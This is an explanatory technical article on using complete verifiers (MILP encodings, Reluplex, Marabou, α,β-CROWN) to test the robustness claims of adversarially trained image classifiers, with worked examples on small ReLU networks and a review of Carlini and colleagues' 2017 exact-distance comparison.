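# Using exact verification to check the robustness claims of empirical adversarial defenses

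## What does a reported robust accuracy show, and what can it hide?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs only very slightly from one the classifier gets right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a deep neural network misclassify an image by adding a change that people can hardly see. They computed the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

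Most of the many defenses researchers have since proposed are empirical, meaning they are training methods or changes to the model, and the only evidence that they are robust is that known attacks fail on them. Exact verification instead uses a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either proves that an input has no adversarial example or finds one. Running a complete verifier on a defended network can confirm or refute the defense's claim, at least if the network is small enough for the verifier to finish. Whether this is worth the considerable computation depends on what the usual figure, robust accuracy, measures.

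### Threat models and attacks

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Most work uses the L-infinity ball, in which each pixel may change by at most ε, independently of the others. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A robustness claim holds only for its own threat model, so a network that resists L-infinity changes may still fail under a different one.

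An attack is a search through the allowed set. The common ones follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, they compute for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the purpose of FGSM is speed, and it does not aim at the closest adversarial example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, and after each one a projection Π moves any pixel that has strayed too far back into the allowed set:

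xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) gives a form of the attack that minimises d(x, x′) + c · g(x′), where d is the distance from the original image, c is a weight, and g falls to zero once the network prefers the class the attacker wants. CW therefore estimates the minimal adversarial distortion, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. The estimate can be too large but never too small, because any adversarial example CW finds is at least as far away as the nearest one.

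### Training against attacks

The best-known empirical defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem. With S for the set of allowed changes and E for the average over the data, the goal is:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

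The inner maximum finds the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD and then updated the weights on the resulting images. Against the strongest attacks they tested, their best network for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, kept more than 89% accuracy, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%.

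PGD only approximates that inner maximum. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, explains that a local search such as PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, an integer program gives the exact value, and a relaxation of the problem gives a provable upper bound. Computing the exact value is infeasible during training because it would mean solving an integer program for every training example in every pass over the data. It is feasible only afterwards, to check a finished network on a limited number of test inputs.

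Certified training takes the upper bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put the two approaches on either side of one inequality:

loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

A common way to compute the certified loss is interval bound propagation. It starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel and pushes these intervals through the network layer by layer, which yields a box containing every output the attacker could cause. If the certified loss is small, the worst-case loss is small too. A small loss under attack doesn't guarantee this, which is why adversarial training counts as an empirical defense and certified training does not. Certified training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training usually gives higher accuracy both on those images and under attack,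 but Melis and colleagues note that the resulting networks are hard to verify. Recent certified training methods mix the two losses and use a verifier after training to prove robustness.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

If an attack finds an adversarial example for a test input that the network classifies correctly, the network is not robust on that input. Anyone can confirm this by feeding the altered input to the network and seeing the wrong label. If the attack finds nothing, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and we can't tell which from the failed attack alone.

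The attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that none of the attacks tried could break. The exact robust accuracy is the share for which no adversarial example exists within the threat model. An input without adversarial examples survives every attack, so the attack accuracy is never below the exact robust accuracy and may be well above it. The difference comes from attack misses, which are inputs that have an adversarial example the attacks failed to find. Verified accuracy, the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust within its time limit, can instead be lower than the exact robust accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that a verifier with loose bounds fails to certify some robust inputs.

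Papers seldom distinguish robust accuracy from attack accuracy. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Mądry and colleagues popularised the term "robust accuracy" for accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps, which is an attack accuracy.

The tutorial chapter shows how such a figure is produced, using a network that classifies MNIST digits and an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1. After ordinary training, PGD with 20 steps raises the error rate to 71%. After adversarial training, the same attack raises it to only 2.8%, so the attack accuracy is 97.2%. Further attacks with FGSM, with twice as many PGD steps and with random starting points all leave the error between 2.6% and 2.9%. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because all of these attacks follow the same network's gradients and would share a blind spot. The chapter also warns that a network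 easily does well against the attack it was trained on, and that someone may later invent a better one.

Reported robust accuracy also depends on how evaluators combine attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend taking the best attack for each image. Suppose one attack breaks 30 of 100 images and another breaks 30 different ones. Each attack alone gives 70% robust accuracy, but together they leave 40%.

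There is a serious argument that PGD usually finds a loss close to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find significantly better maxima, but acknowledged that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient steps don't reach. Even 100,000 points sample the space sparsely, since it has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. PGD also maximizes the loss only as a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is a wrong label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that this mismatch makes common attacks overestimate robustness.

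### Gradient masking

All of this assumes that the gradient is informative. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, whether or not any exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes masking from robustness geometrically. In a truly robust network, the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, lies further from the input. In a masked network, the boundary may stay where it was while the gradient points in an unhelpful direction. One network in the paper's experiments, trained on FGSM examples, had 73% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

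An attack can fail because the gradient is too flat to follow. Defensive distillation, an early defense, trains a network on the class probabilities that another network produces. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that it stopped standard attacks by enlarging the inputs to the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. With inputs that large, the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, and the loss barely changes when the pixels change. Carlini and Wagner scaled these inputs back down, made two other minor changes to the attack, and made the network assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a class they chose, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

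Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable. They distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation has no usable derivative. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense randomises the network or the input. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defense chains many network evaluations into one very deep computation.

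### The defenses of ICLR 2018

These categories come from a case study by Athalye and colleagues, who examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed, without proof, that their defenses were robust against a white-box attacker, who has full access to the network. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model stated in the defense's paper.

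Thermometer encoding is an example of shattered gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 with ten levels becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and this rounding has no useful derivative. The paper that proposed it reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 when the encoding was combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forward unchanged but replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training reaches without the encoding.

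Another defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The paper reported 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet under its strongest attack and dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model, claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The paper had set aside attacks on the whole pipeline because the gradients vanish and the attack requires a lot of computation. An attack using an approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues object in general to treating the computation an attack requires as evidence of robustness. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on one defense and one second on another, they argue, the first is no more robust.

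Under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, PGD adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, which matches the original claim. A related method also kept roughly the modest accuracy originally reported for it. These results are still evidence from failed attacks, although the attacks were better. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one working attack is enough to bypass a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

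They also listed signs that suggest masking: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one; a black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, does better than a white-box attack; random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not; the attack's success rate does not rise with a larger ε, or stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit. The absence of these signs does not rule out masking, although other researchers soon assumed that it did. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some masked networks exhibit none of them.

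### Attack evaluation since 2018

Testing of defenses has become stricter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends, among other things, using adaptive attacks (attacks built with knowledge of the particular defense), running a diverse set of attacks, and checking that each attack has converged. For routine comparisons, most researchers now run AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench benchmark.

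A fixed ensemble of attacks makes figures comparable, but it cannot adapt to a new defense. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes how Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a model that beat the RobustBench leaderboard, and how Zhang and colleagues then used adaptive attacks to show that it was still very vulnerable. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks broke all thirteen defenses in another study, which covered work published between 2018 and 2020. The paper still considers adversarial training empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

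Breaking defenses is now partly automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown over thirty published defenses to be ineffective, and it introduces a benchmark in which language-model agents must write the attack. In the conference version, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of exercise-style defenses and 37% of those with real research code. The task suits a benchmark because a successful attack is easy to check by computing accuracy on the altered images. A failed attack is still ambiguous, so the 63% of research defenses that survived may be robust or may only have been awkward to attack.

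A complete verifier removes this ambiguity, since its "no" comes with a proof. It can therefore answer three questions about an empirical defense:

- Is the robustness real? Where attacks fail, the verifier either proves that no adversarial example exists or produces the one that the attacks missed.
- Is the nearest adversarial example further away than before? In 2017 Carlini, Katz and colleagues called it an open question whether training against strong attacks such as PGD protects against all attacks or only against current ones. Comparing the minimal adversarial distortion with and without the defense settles this for the inputs tested.
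- Is the reported figure right? Each attack miss that the verifier finds lowers the attack accuracy towards the exact robust accuracy.

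## How does an exact verifier check a defended network?

A complete verifier checks one test input at a time. The trained network's weights are fixed, so the only unknowns are the pixel values an attacker may choose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a report on the field's yearly comparison of tools, defines each verification task, called an instance, as a network, a property and a time limit. For robustness, the property describes a counterexample, which is an image in the allowed set that the network assigns to any class other than the correct one. The input is robust exactly when no such image exists.

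The check of a whole defense then runs as follows:

1. Fix the weights and the threat model. For example, each pixel may change by at most 0.1 and must stay between 0 and 1.
2. Run the network on N unaltered test images and set aside those it misclassifies. They count as failures from the start.
3. Attack the remaining images, for instance with PGD. Each success settles its image.
4. Give the survivors to the verifier, with a time limit for each.
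5. Sort the results into proofs of robustness, counterexamples and timeouts.

Attacks are run before the verifier because they take little compute. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes a description of one tool, NNV, that follows this order. NNV first tries a fixed number of sample inputs. It then looks for a proof using a coarse approximation of the network, then finer ones and, where possible, an exact analysis, until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

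Attacks can also find adversarial examples that a slow verifier doesn't reach in time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, checked one MNIST network with three different solvers and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The commercial solver Gurobi settled every image and found that the network fails on 4.38% of them. The open-source solver GLPK could only place this share between 3.50% and 7.30%. The PGD attack found failures on 4.11% of the images, more than GLPK's lower bound.

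### The tally

Let V be the number of attack misses, P the number of proofs and T the number of timeouts. Every image that survived the attacks falls into one of these groups, so:

attack accuracy = (V + P + T) / N

P / N ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ (P + T) / N

The lower bound treats every timeout as a failure and the upper bound treats every timeout as robust. P/N is the verified accuracy.

Suppose a network misclassifies 40 of N = 1,000 test images and the attacks break another 60, so its accuracy under attack is 90%. If the verifier proves 845 of the remaining 900 robust, finds counterexamples for V = 25 and times out on T = 30, the exact robust accuracy lies between 84.5% and 87.5%. The accuracy under attack therefore overstates it by at least 2.5 percentage points (V/N) and at most 5.5 ((V + T)/N). A longer time limit can only narrow this range, and without timeouts the verifier gives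 a single value.

An evaluator should report T alongside P and V, because a timeout is not evidence of robustness. Reporting only the 25 counterexamples makes the defense look more robust than the check showed, and reporting only the 84.5% may make it look less robust.

### Two small networks on which PGD fails

Take a network with a single input x, which is 0 in the unaltered image and which the attacker may move anywhere between −1 and 1. Its margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

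margin(x) = 1 − 4 · max(x − 0.5, 0)

The network is correct only when the margin is positive, and a tie counts here as a mistake. The margin is 1 from x = 0 to x = 0.5, then falls to zero at x = 0.75 and −1 at x = 1. Every x from 0.75 to 1 is therefore an adversarial example, and the minimal adversarial distortion is 0.75.

PGD started at x = 0 never finds any of the adversarial examples. The margin is flat there, so the gradient and its sign are both zero, and x doesn't move no matter how many steps PGD takes or how large they are.

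A random start succeeds if it lands above 0.5, where the gradient pushes x up to 1. This is a quarter of the allowed range, so one random start has a 25% chance of succeeding. Ten independent starts have a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, chance of finding an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues describe the general rule that the success rate of PGD with one random start equals the share of the allowed region from which its steps lead to an adversarial example. With many pixels, this share can be tiny. If ten pixels all had to start in the top quarter of their ranges, only about one random start in a million would succeed.

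If the factor is 1.5 instead of 4, the margin is still flat around x = 0, but it falls only to 1 − 1.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, so the network is robust for the whole allowed range. The steep network (factor 4) and the shallow network (factor 1.5) both have masked gradients at the unaltered input, and PGD started there fails in the same way on both, although only the steep network has adversarial examples.

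### The network as a mixed-integer program

A ReLU network consists mostly of weighted sums, which a MILP solver accepts directly as linear equations. Convolutions, average pooling, the shortcut connections in residual networks and, after training, batch normalisation can also be written as linear equations. The ReLU, y = max(x, 0), has two linear pieces, and a variable that must be 0 or 1 can select between them.

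Suppose we know that the ReLU's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues encode the ReLU with these constraints:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, and since y ≥ 0, y must equal 0. Because y ≥ x, x must be at most 0. The fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x − l, which already holds because y = 0 and x is never below l. If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x, and since y ≥ x, y must equal x. Because y ≥ 0, x must be at least 0. The third constraint becomes y ≤ u, which already holds because y = x and x is never above u. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs (x, y) that the ReLU produces.

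This encoding includes neither gradients nor the softmax. The verifier can omit the softmax because applying the softmax never changes which class has the highest score. A defense that only hampers gradients, such as defensive distillation, therefore does not change the problem the verifier solves.

The two small networks each have one ReLU, and its input is x − 0.5. With x between −1 and 1, this input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. The constraints become:

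y ≥ 0

y ≥ x − 0.5

y ≤ 0.5 · a

y ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5 · (1 − a)

The solver minimises the margin, which is 1 − 4y for the steep network and 1 − 1.5y for the shallow one. With a = 0, y is 0 and the margin is 1 in both networks. With a = 1, y equals x − 0.5 and x lies between 0.5 and 1. The margin is smallest when y is largest, at x = 1 and y = 0.5, where it is −1 for the steep network and 0.25 for the shallow one.

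Because a has no other values, these two cases cover every allowed x. For the steep network, the solver returns x = 1 as a counterexample, which counts as an attack miss if PGD from x = 0 was the only attack. For the shallow network, the minimum of 0.25 proves robustness.

### Why the verifier needs tight bounds

Each unstable ReLU has two cases, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to try one by one. MILP solvers avoid most of them with branch and bound. The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. This relaxed problem allows everything the network can do and some things it can't, so its smallest margin is never above the true one. If the relaxed margin is positive, the input is robust and the solver stops. Otherwise it picks one of the variables a, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1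 in another, and solves the relaxed problem again in each. It drops a branch once its relaxed margin is positive.

How often the solver has to branch depends on l and u. In the relaxed problem, the two upper constraints on y together amount to:

y ≤ u · (x − l) / (u − l)

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses a triangle around the ReLU's graph. The triangle gets smaller as l and u get closer together.

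For the shallow network with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, the relaxed problem already gives a smallest margin of 0.25, so the solver needs no branching. With looser bounds of −10 and 10, the relaxed problem lets y reach 5.25 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.5. The relaxed margin is then −6.875, which is inconclusive, and the solver must try both values of a to get 0.25 again. Loose bounds slow the solver, but its answer is still correct as long as the ReLU's input stays within them.

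Tight bounds can also remove a ReLU from the search. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always passes its input on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, its output is always 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable and needs no variable a. Tjeng and colleagues checked an MNIST network from certified training that had 4,804 ReLUs. On average, only about 121 of them were unstable when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Networks from adversarial training tend to leave more ReLUs unstable, which is one reason they take longer to check.

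Verifiers compute the bounds layer by layer. The quickest way is interval arithmetic, which certified training also uses. To find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. This is exact for the first layer, because the pixels vary independently. In deeper layers the bounds are too loose, because the method assumes all units can take their extreme values at once, even though they depend on the same pixels. A slower method relaxes all the ReLUs that feed into a unit and solves two linear programs, one for the unit's largest input and one for its smallest.

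Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only when it cannot determine the sign of a ReLU's input, because a tighter bound would not improve the encoding once the sign is certain. On the same MNIST network, this reduced the average time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. Computing the bounds only for the small set of images the attacker can reach had a larger effect. When they used bounds valid for every possible image, the average time rose to 58 seconds, not counting the initial computation of those bounds, and the solver explored about 650 branches per image instead of about two.

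Even with the best l and u, the relaxed encoding can allow outputs that the ReLU cannot produce. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) proves that the encoding is as tight as possible when a ReLU has a single input variable, but not when its input is a sum of several. For example, consider a ReLU applied to x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the sum is −0.5 and the true output is 0, yet the relaxed constraints allow an output of 0.25 because they depend only on the sum, not on the individual values of x₁ and x₂. The extra constraint y ≤ 0.5 · x₂, which the true ReLU always satisfies, rules out the false value. In the paper's experiments on MNIST networks, constraints of this kind could make Gurobi faster by orders of magnitude.

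### More than two classes

A classifier for ten digits has nine wrong classes, and an adversarial example may lead to any of them. Tjeng and colleagues express this in one misclassification constraint, where f gives the network's scores and x′ is the altered image:

f_correct(x′) < max over the wrong classes of f_wrong(x′)

The verifier combines this constraint with the encoding of the network and the limits on each pixel, then uses the solver to search for an x′ that satisfies them all. If none exists, the input is robust. Encoding the maximum takes one extra variable per class. Exactly one of these must be 1, and it marks the class with the highest score. Before solving, the verifier can drop any class whose score has an upper bound below another class's lower bound, since that class cannot have the highest score. On the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, this removed more than six classes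 per image on average.

Alternatively, the verifier can check each wrong class separately. The input then counts as robust only if the verifier proves robustness against all nine. Checking only the class with the second-highest score on the unaltered image is not enough, because the nearest adversarial example may belong to a different class.

### How Reluplex answers the same question

An SMT solver decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to build such a solver for ReLU networks. Given the network, the pixel limits and a wrong output, the solver returns SAT if there is an adversarial example, meaning an input within those limits that produces that output, and UNSAT if there is none.

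Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and needs no variables restricted to 0 or 1. During the search, b and f can temporarily violate the rule f = max(b, 0). The solver starts with provisional values for all variables, then repeatedly corrects a variable outside its bounds or a pair that violates the rule. Each correction may cause new violations, which the solver then corrects.

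For the steep network, the solver checks whether the margin can be 0 or less. It starts with x = 0, so b = −0.5, f = 0 and the margin is 1. The solver lowers the margin to 0, which raises f to 0.25 because the margin equals 1 − 4f. This breaks the ReLU rule, since b = −0.5 should give f = 0, so the solver raises b to 0.25, which moves x to 0.75. All the constraints now hold, and the answer is SAT with x = 0.75. The flat region that stopped PGD does not stop the solver, because it worked back from the wrong output to the input.

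For the shallow network, a margin of 0 or less requires f to be at least 2/3. Since f is then above zero, the ReLU is active and b must also be at least 2/3. But x is at most 1, so b is at most 0.5. These bounds contradict each other, so the answer is UNSAT.

In larger networks, corrections alone don't always give an answer. When Katz and colleagues' program had corrected the same pair five times, it split the problem into one case with b ≥ 0 and one with b ≤ 0. In tests on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, the program often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before the tighter bounds determined which case applied to each of the rest. This isn't guaranteed. Katz and colleagues proved that the general question is NP-complete by showing how to turn any formula of a standard logical problem, 3-SAT, into a ReLU network that can reach a given output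 only if the formula can be true. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

### From yes-or-no answers to a minimal distortion

Each answer covers only one ε, so finding the distance to the nearest adversarial example takes a series of answers. Binary search over ε works because an adversarial example within some distance is also within every larger distance.

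Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex in this way. They kept two numbers for each image: the distance of the closest known adversarial example, and the largest distance within which the solver had proved that there was none. The CW attack supplied the first, and the second started at 0. Each query tested a distance between the two. SAT lowered the first number and UNSAT raised the second, until they were less than 0.001 apart. For the steep network, a search that starts from the adversarial example at x = 1 first tests 0.5 and gets UNSAT, then tests 0.75 and gets SAT. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries bring it below 0.001. A search that starts from an adversarial example at distance 0.06 needs only six, which matters because each query can be slow.

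A proof tends to take longer when it covers a larger distance. Katz and colleagues took 6 seconds to prove that one input to an aircraft network had no adversarial example within a distance of 0.01, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. On another input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025, so the minimal distortion lay between these two values.

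When a query timed out, Carlini and colleagues used the closest adversarial example found by then, whose distance is only an upper bound on the minimal distortion. They reported averages with and without these cases, and only the averages without them are based entirely on proven minima.

A MILP solver can find the minimal distortion directly by treating ε as a variable e. It minimises e subject to the misclassification constraint and the requirement that every pixel differ from the original by at most e. For the steep network, a margin of 0 requires y = 0.25, so a must be 1 and x must be 0.75, which gives e = 0.75. The shallow network would need y = 2/3 and therefore x = 7/6, which is outside the allowed range.

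Exact verifiers can also use other measures of distance, with different computational requirements. The L1 distance, the sum of the changes over all pixels, is linear and adds no binary variables to a MILP. To express it in Reluplex, Carlini and colleagues had to add one ReLU per pixel, 784 for an MNIST image, and those searches generally took longer. The L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, makes the objective quadratic, so it needs a solver that can handle quadratic objectives.

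### Current verifiers

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now uses a different procedure by default. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure, which adds up how far all the ReLU pairs are from obeying their rule and tries to reduce the total to zero. If the total can't be reduced to zero, Marabou splits the ReLU with the largest effect on it. Marabou can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a MILP, because the two approaches often do well on different problems.

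The tool that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound, but it computes bounds by propagating linear upper and lower bounds through the network on a graphics processor instead of solving a linear program in each branch. It tunes these bounds by gradient ascent. Ladner and colleagues note that it uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks, with the tuned bounds as l and u. Because the gradients only serve to improve the bounds, poor gradients might leave the bounds loose and cause a timeout, but the bounds would still be valid.

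The competition organisers rerun the network on every counterexample a tool returns. They require the altered image to lie strictly within the allowed set, and allow for small rounding errors only in the network's output. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce a valid one. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool does better to give no answer when its result is uncertain.

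A proof of robustness is harder to check than a counterexample because it covers infinitely many images. Wu and colleagues describe a mode in which Marabou records a certificate along with each UNSAT answer. The certificate is a tree that contains every case split. Each branch ends with a list of coefficients for combining the linear constraints into a single equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy. A separate program can confirm each contradiction in the tree without repeating the search. In the 2024 version, this mode worked with only some of Marabou's features and not with parallel solving.

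## Does adversarial training really move adversarial examples further away?

If an attack's estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example grows after adversarial training, either the adversarial examples have moved away or the attack has become worse at finding them. We can determine which only by computing the exact distance.

### An early warning from an incomplete method

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) raised this problem in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, a year before anyone had exact distances for a defended network. They wrote the distance to the nearest adversarial example as a constraint problem in which each ReLU has two cases. Solving this exactly is too slow, so they fixed every ReLU to the case that applies to the original image. This left a linear program that took about 1.5 seconds per image to solve. They also considered only one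 wrong class, the one with the second-highest score.

Either shortcut can make the computed distance too large but never too small. In the steep one-ReLU network on which PGD fails, the ReLU is inactive at x = 0, so the linear program searches only where x is at most 0.5 and misses the adversarial example at 0.75. The method is therefore a strong attack but not a complete verifier.

The linear program was still good enough to expose a defense that had overfitted to its own attack. Bastani and colleagues took LeNet, a convolutional network with 99.08% accuracy on MNIST, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 20 of its 255 grey levels. They retrained the network for two rounds on adversarial examples from L-BFGS, the search method of Szegedy and colleagues. Measured with L-BFGS, the share of test images with an adversarial example fell from 1.32% to 0.99%. Measured with the linear program,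 it fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%. FGSM found only one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images.

Retraining on examples from the linear program seemed to work better. The share fell from 7.15% to 5.03% when measured with the linear program and from 1.32% to 1.12% when measured with L-BFGS. But the same method produced both the training examples and the measurement for the first drop, a weakness that Bastani and colleagues criticised in others' work. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the same retraining lowered the share only from 61.5% to 59.6%.

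### The exact comparison of 2017

Carlini and colleagues then used exact distances to evaluate adversarial training with PGD. They trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 ReLU units, and a second network of the same shape on PGD examples. For ten test images, they looked for the smallest change that would make each network output each of the nine wrong digits, which gives 90 pairs of image and target digit. They ran their binary search with CW and Reluplex on each pair, to a precision of 0.001.

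With the L-infinity distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the undefended network and 81 on the PGD-trained one. Carlini and colleagues compared the networks on the 35 searches that finished on both.

| Average over the 35 pairs | Undefended network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance found by CW | 0.042 | 0.180 |
| Exact minimal distance | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| Gap between the two, averaged over pairs | 12.3% | 11.2% |

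The exact distance rose by a factor of about 4.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average smallest change grew from about 10 grey levels out of 255 to about 42. The paper calls this an improvement "by an average of 423%", but the new distance is 423% of the old one, which is an increase of 323%.

In 7 of the 35 pairs, the nearest adversarial example was closer on the PGD-trained network than on the undefended one, by 12.8% on average. Adversarial training minimises the average loss over the data, so it can make a network worse on some images even if it improves on most. If the seven pairs started near the average distance, the distance for the other 28 must have grown about fivefold.

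These are distances to a particular wrong digit. An image's minimal adversarial distortion is the smallest of its nine distances, so the averages of 0.039 and 0.165 are probably higher than the average minimal distortion. A shorter distance to one digit also may not bring the image's nearest adversarial example closer, since that example may be classified as a different digit.

### Did the training only defeat its own attack?

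For each of the 35 pairs, Reluplex proved that no adversarial example of the target class lies closer than the distance it reports, up to a tolerance of 0.001. This holds for any attack, so the PGD-trained network had not simply become harder for PGD or CW to attack.

Carlini and colleagues also used the gap between CW's distance and the exact distance to test for overfitting. If training had only taught the network to mislead gradient-based attacks, CW's distance would have risen to 0.18 while the exact distance stayed near 0.039, and CW would have overestimated the true minimum more than fourfold. Instead, the gap was about 12% on the undefended network and 11% on the trained one. An evaluator using CW alone would have measured a 4.3-fold increase, close to the exact 4.2-fold increase.

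The percentages in the table are averages of the gaps for individual pairs, so a pair with a tiny distance counts as much as one with a large distance. Comparing the average distances gives smaller gaps, about 7% on the undefended network and 8% on the trained one. By either measure, CW was about as accurate on both networks.

CW was much less accurate on some inputs. For an image of a 9 on the PGD-trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than those from CW. Carlini and colleagues examined the most extreme cases and found that gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. This happened for most target digits of the same image, so an attack that does badly on one target will often do badly on the others.

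Restarting the attack from random nearby points did not help much. Gradient descent did reach the nearest adversarial example when Carlini and colleagues first took a small step from the image towards the exact solution, but an attacker who doesn't already know the solution can't take that step. If CW finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.20 and the nearest one is 40% closer, at 0.12, then the image is an attack miss for CW at every ε between these values, even though CW looks accurate on average.

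### What 35 pairs leave open

The 35 pairs come from at most ten images, and the results for different targets of the same image are related, so the effective sample is smaller than 35. The experiment also covers only one architecture with 72 ReLUs, trained once with the defense and once without. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their results hold only for the networks and inputs they tested, and that they did not know how to choose a representative set of inputs.

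The choice of pairs may also bias the factor of 4.2. Reluplex finished only 38 searches on the undefended network, and proofs tend to take longer for larger distances, so the finished searches may be those with unusually close adversarial examples. This would make the undefended network look less robust than it is. We can't tell how much this biases the factor, because the distances on the adversarially trained network might also be unusual for these pairs.

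The comparison could also use 46 of the discarded pairs, for which Reluplex finished on the trained network but not on the undefended one. The true distance on the undefended network can't be larger than the distance to the closest known adversarial example, so subtracting that known distance from the exact distance on the trained network gives a guaranteed lower bound on the increase. Including these pairs would raise the total from 35 to 81, though the 46 added pairs would provide only lower bounds.

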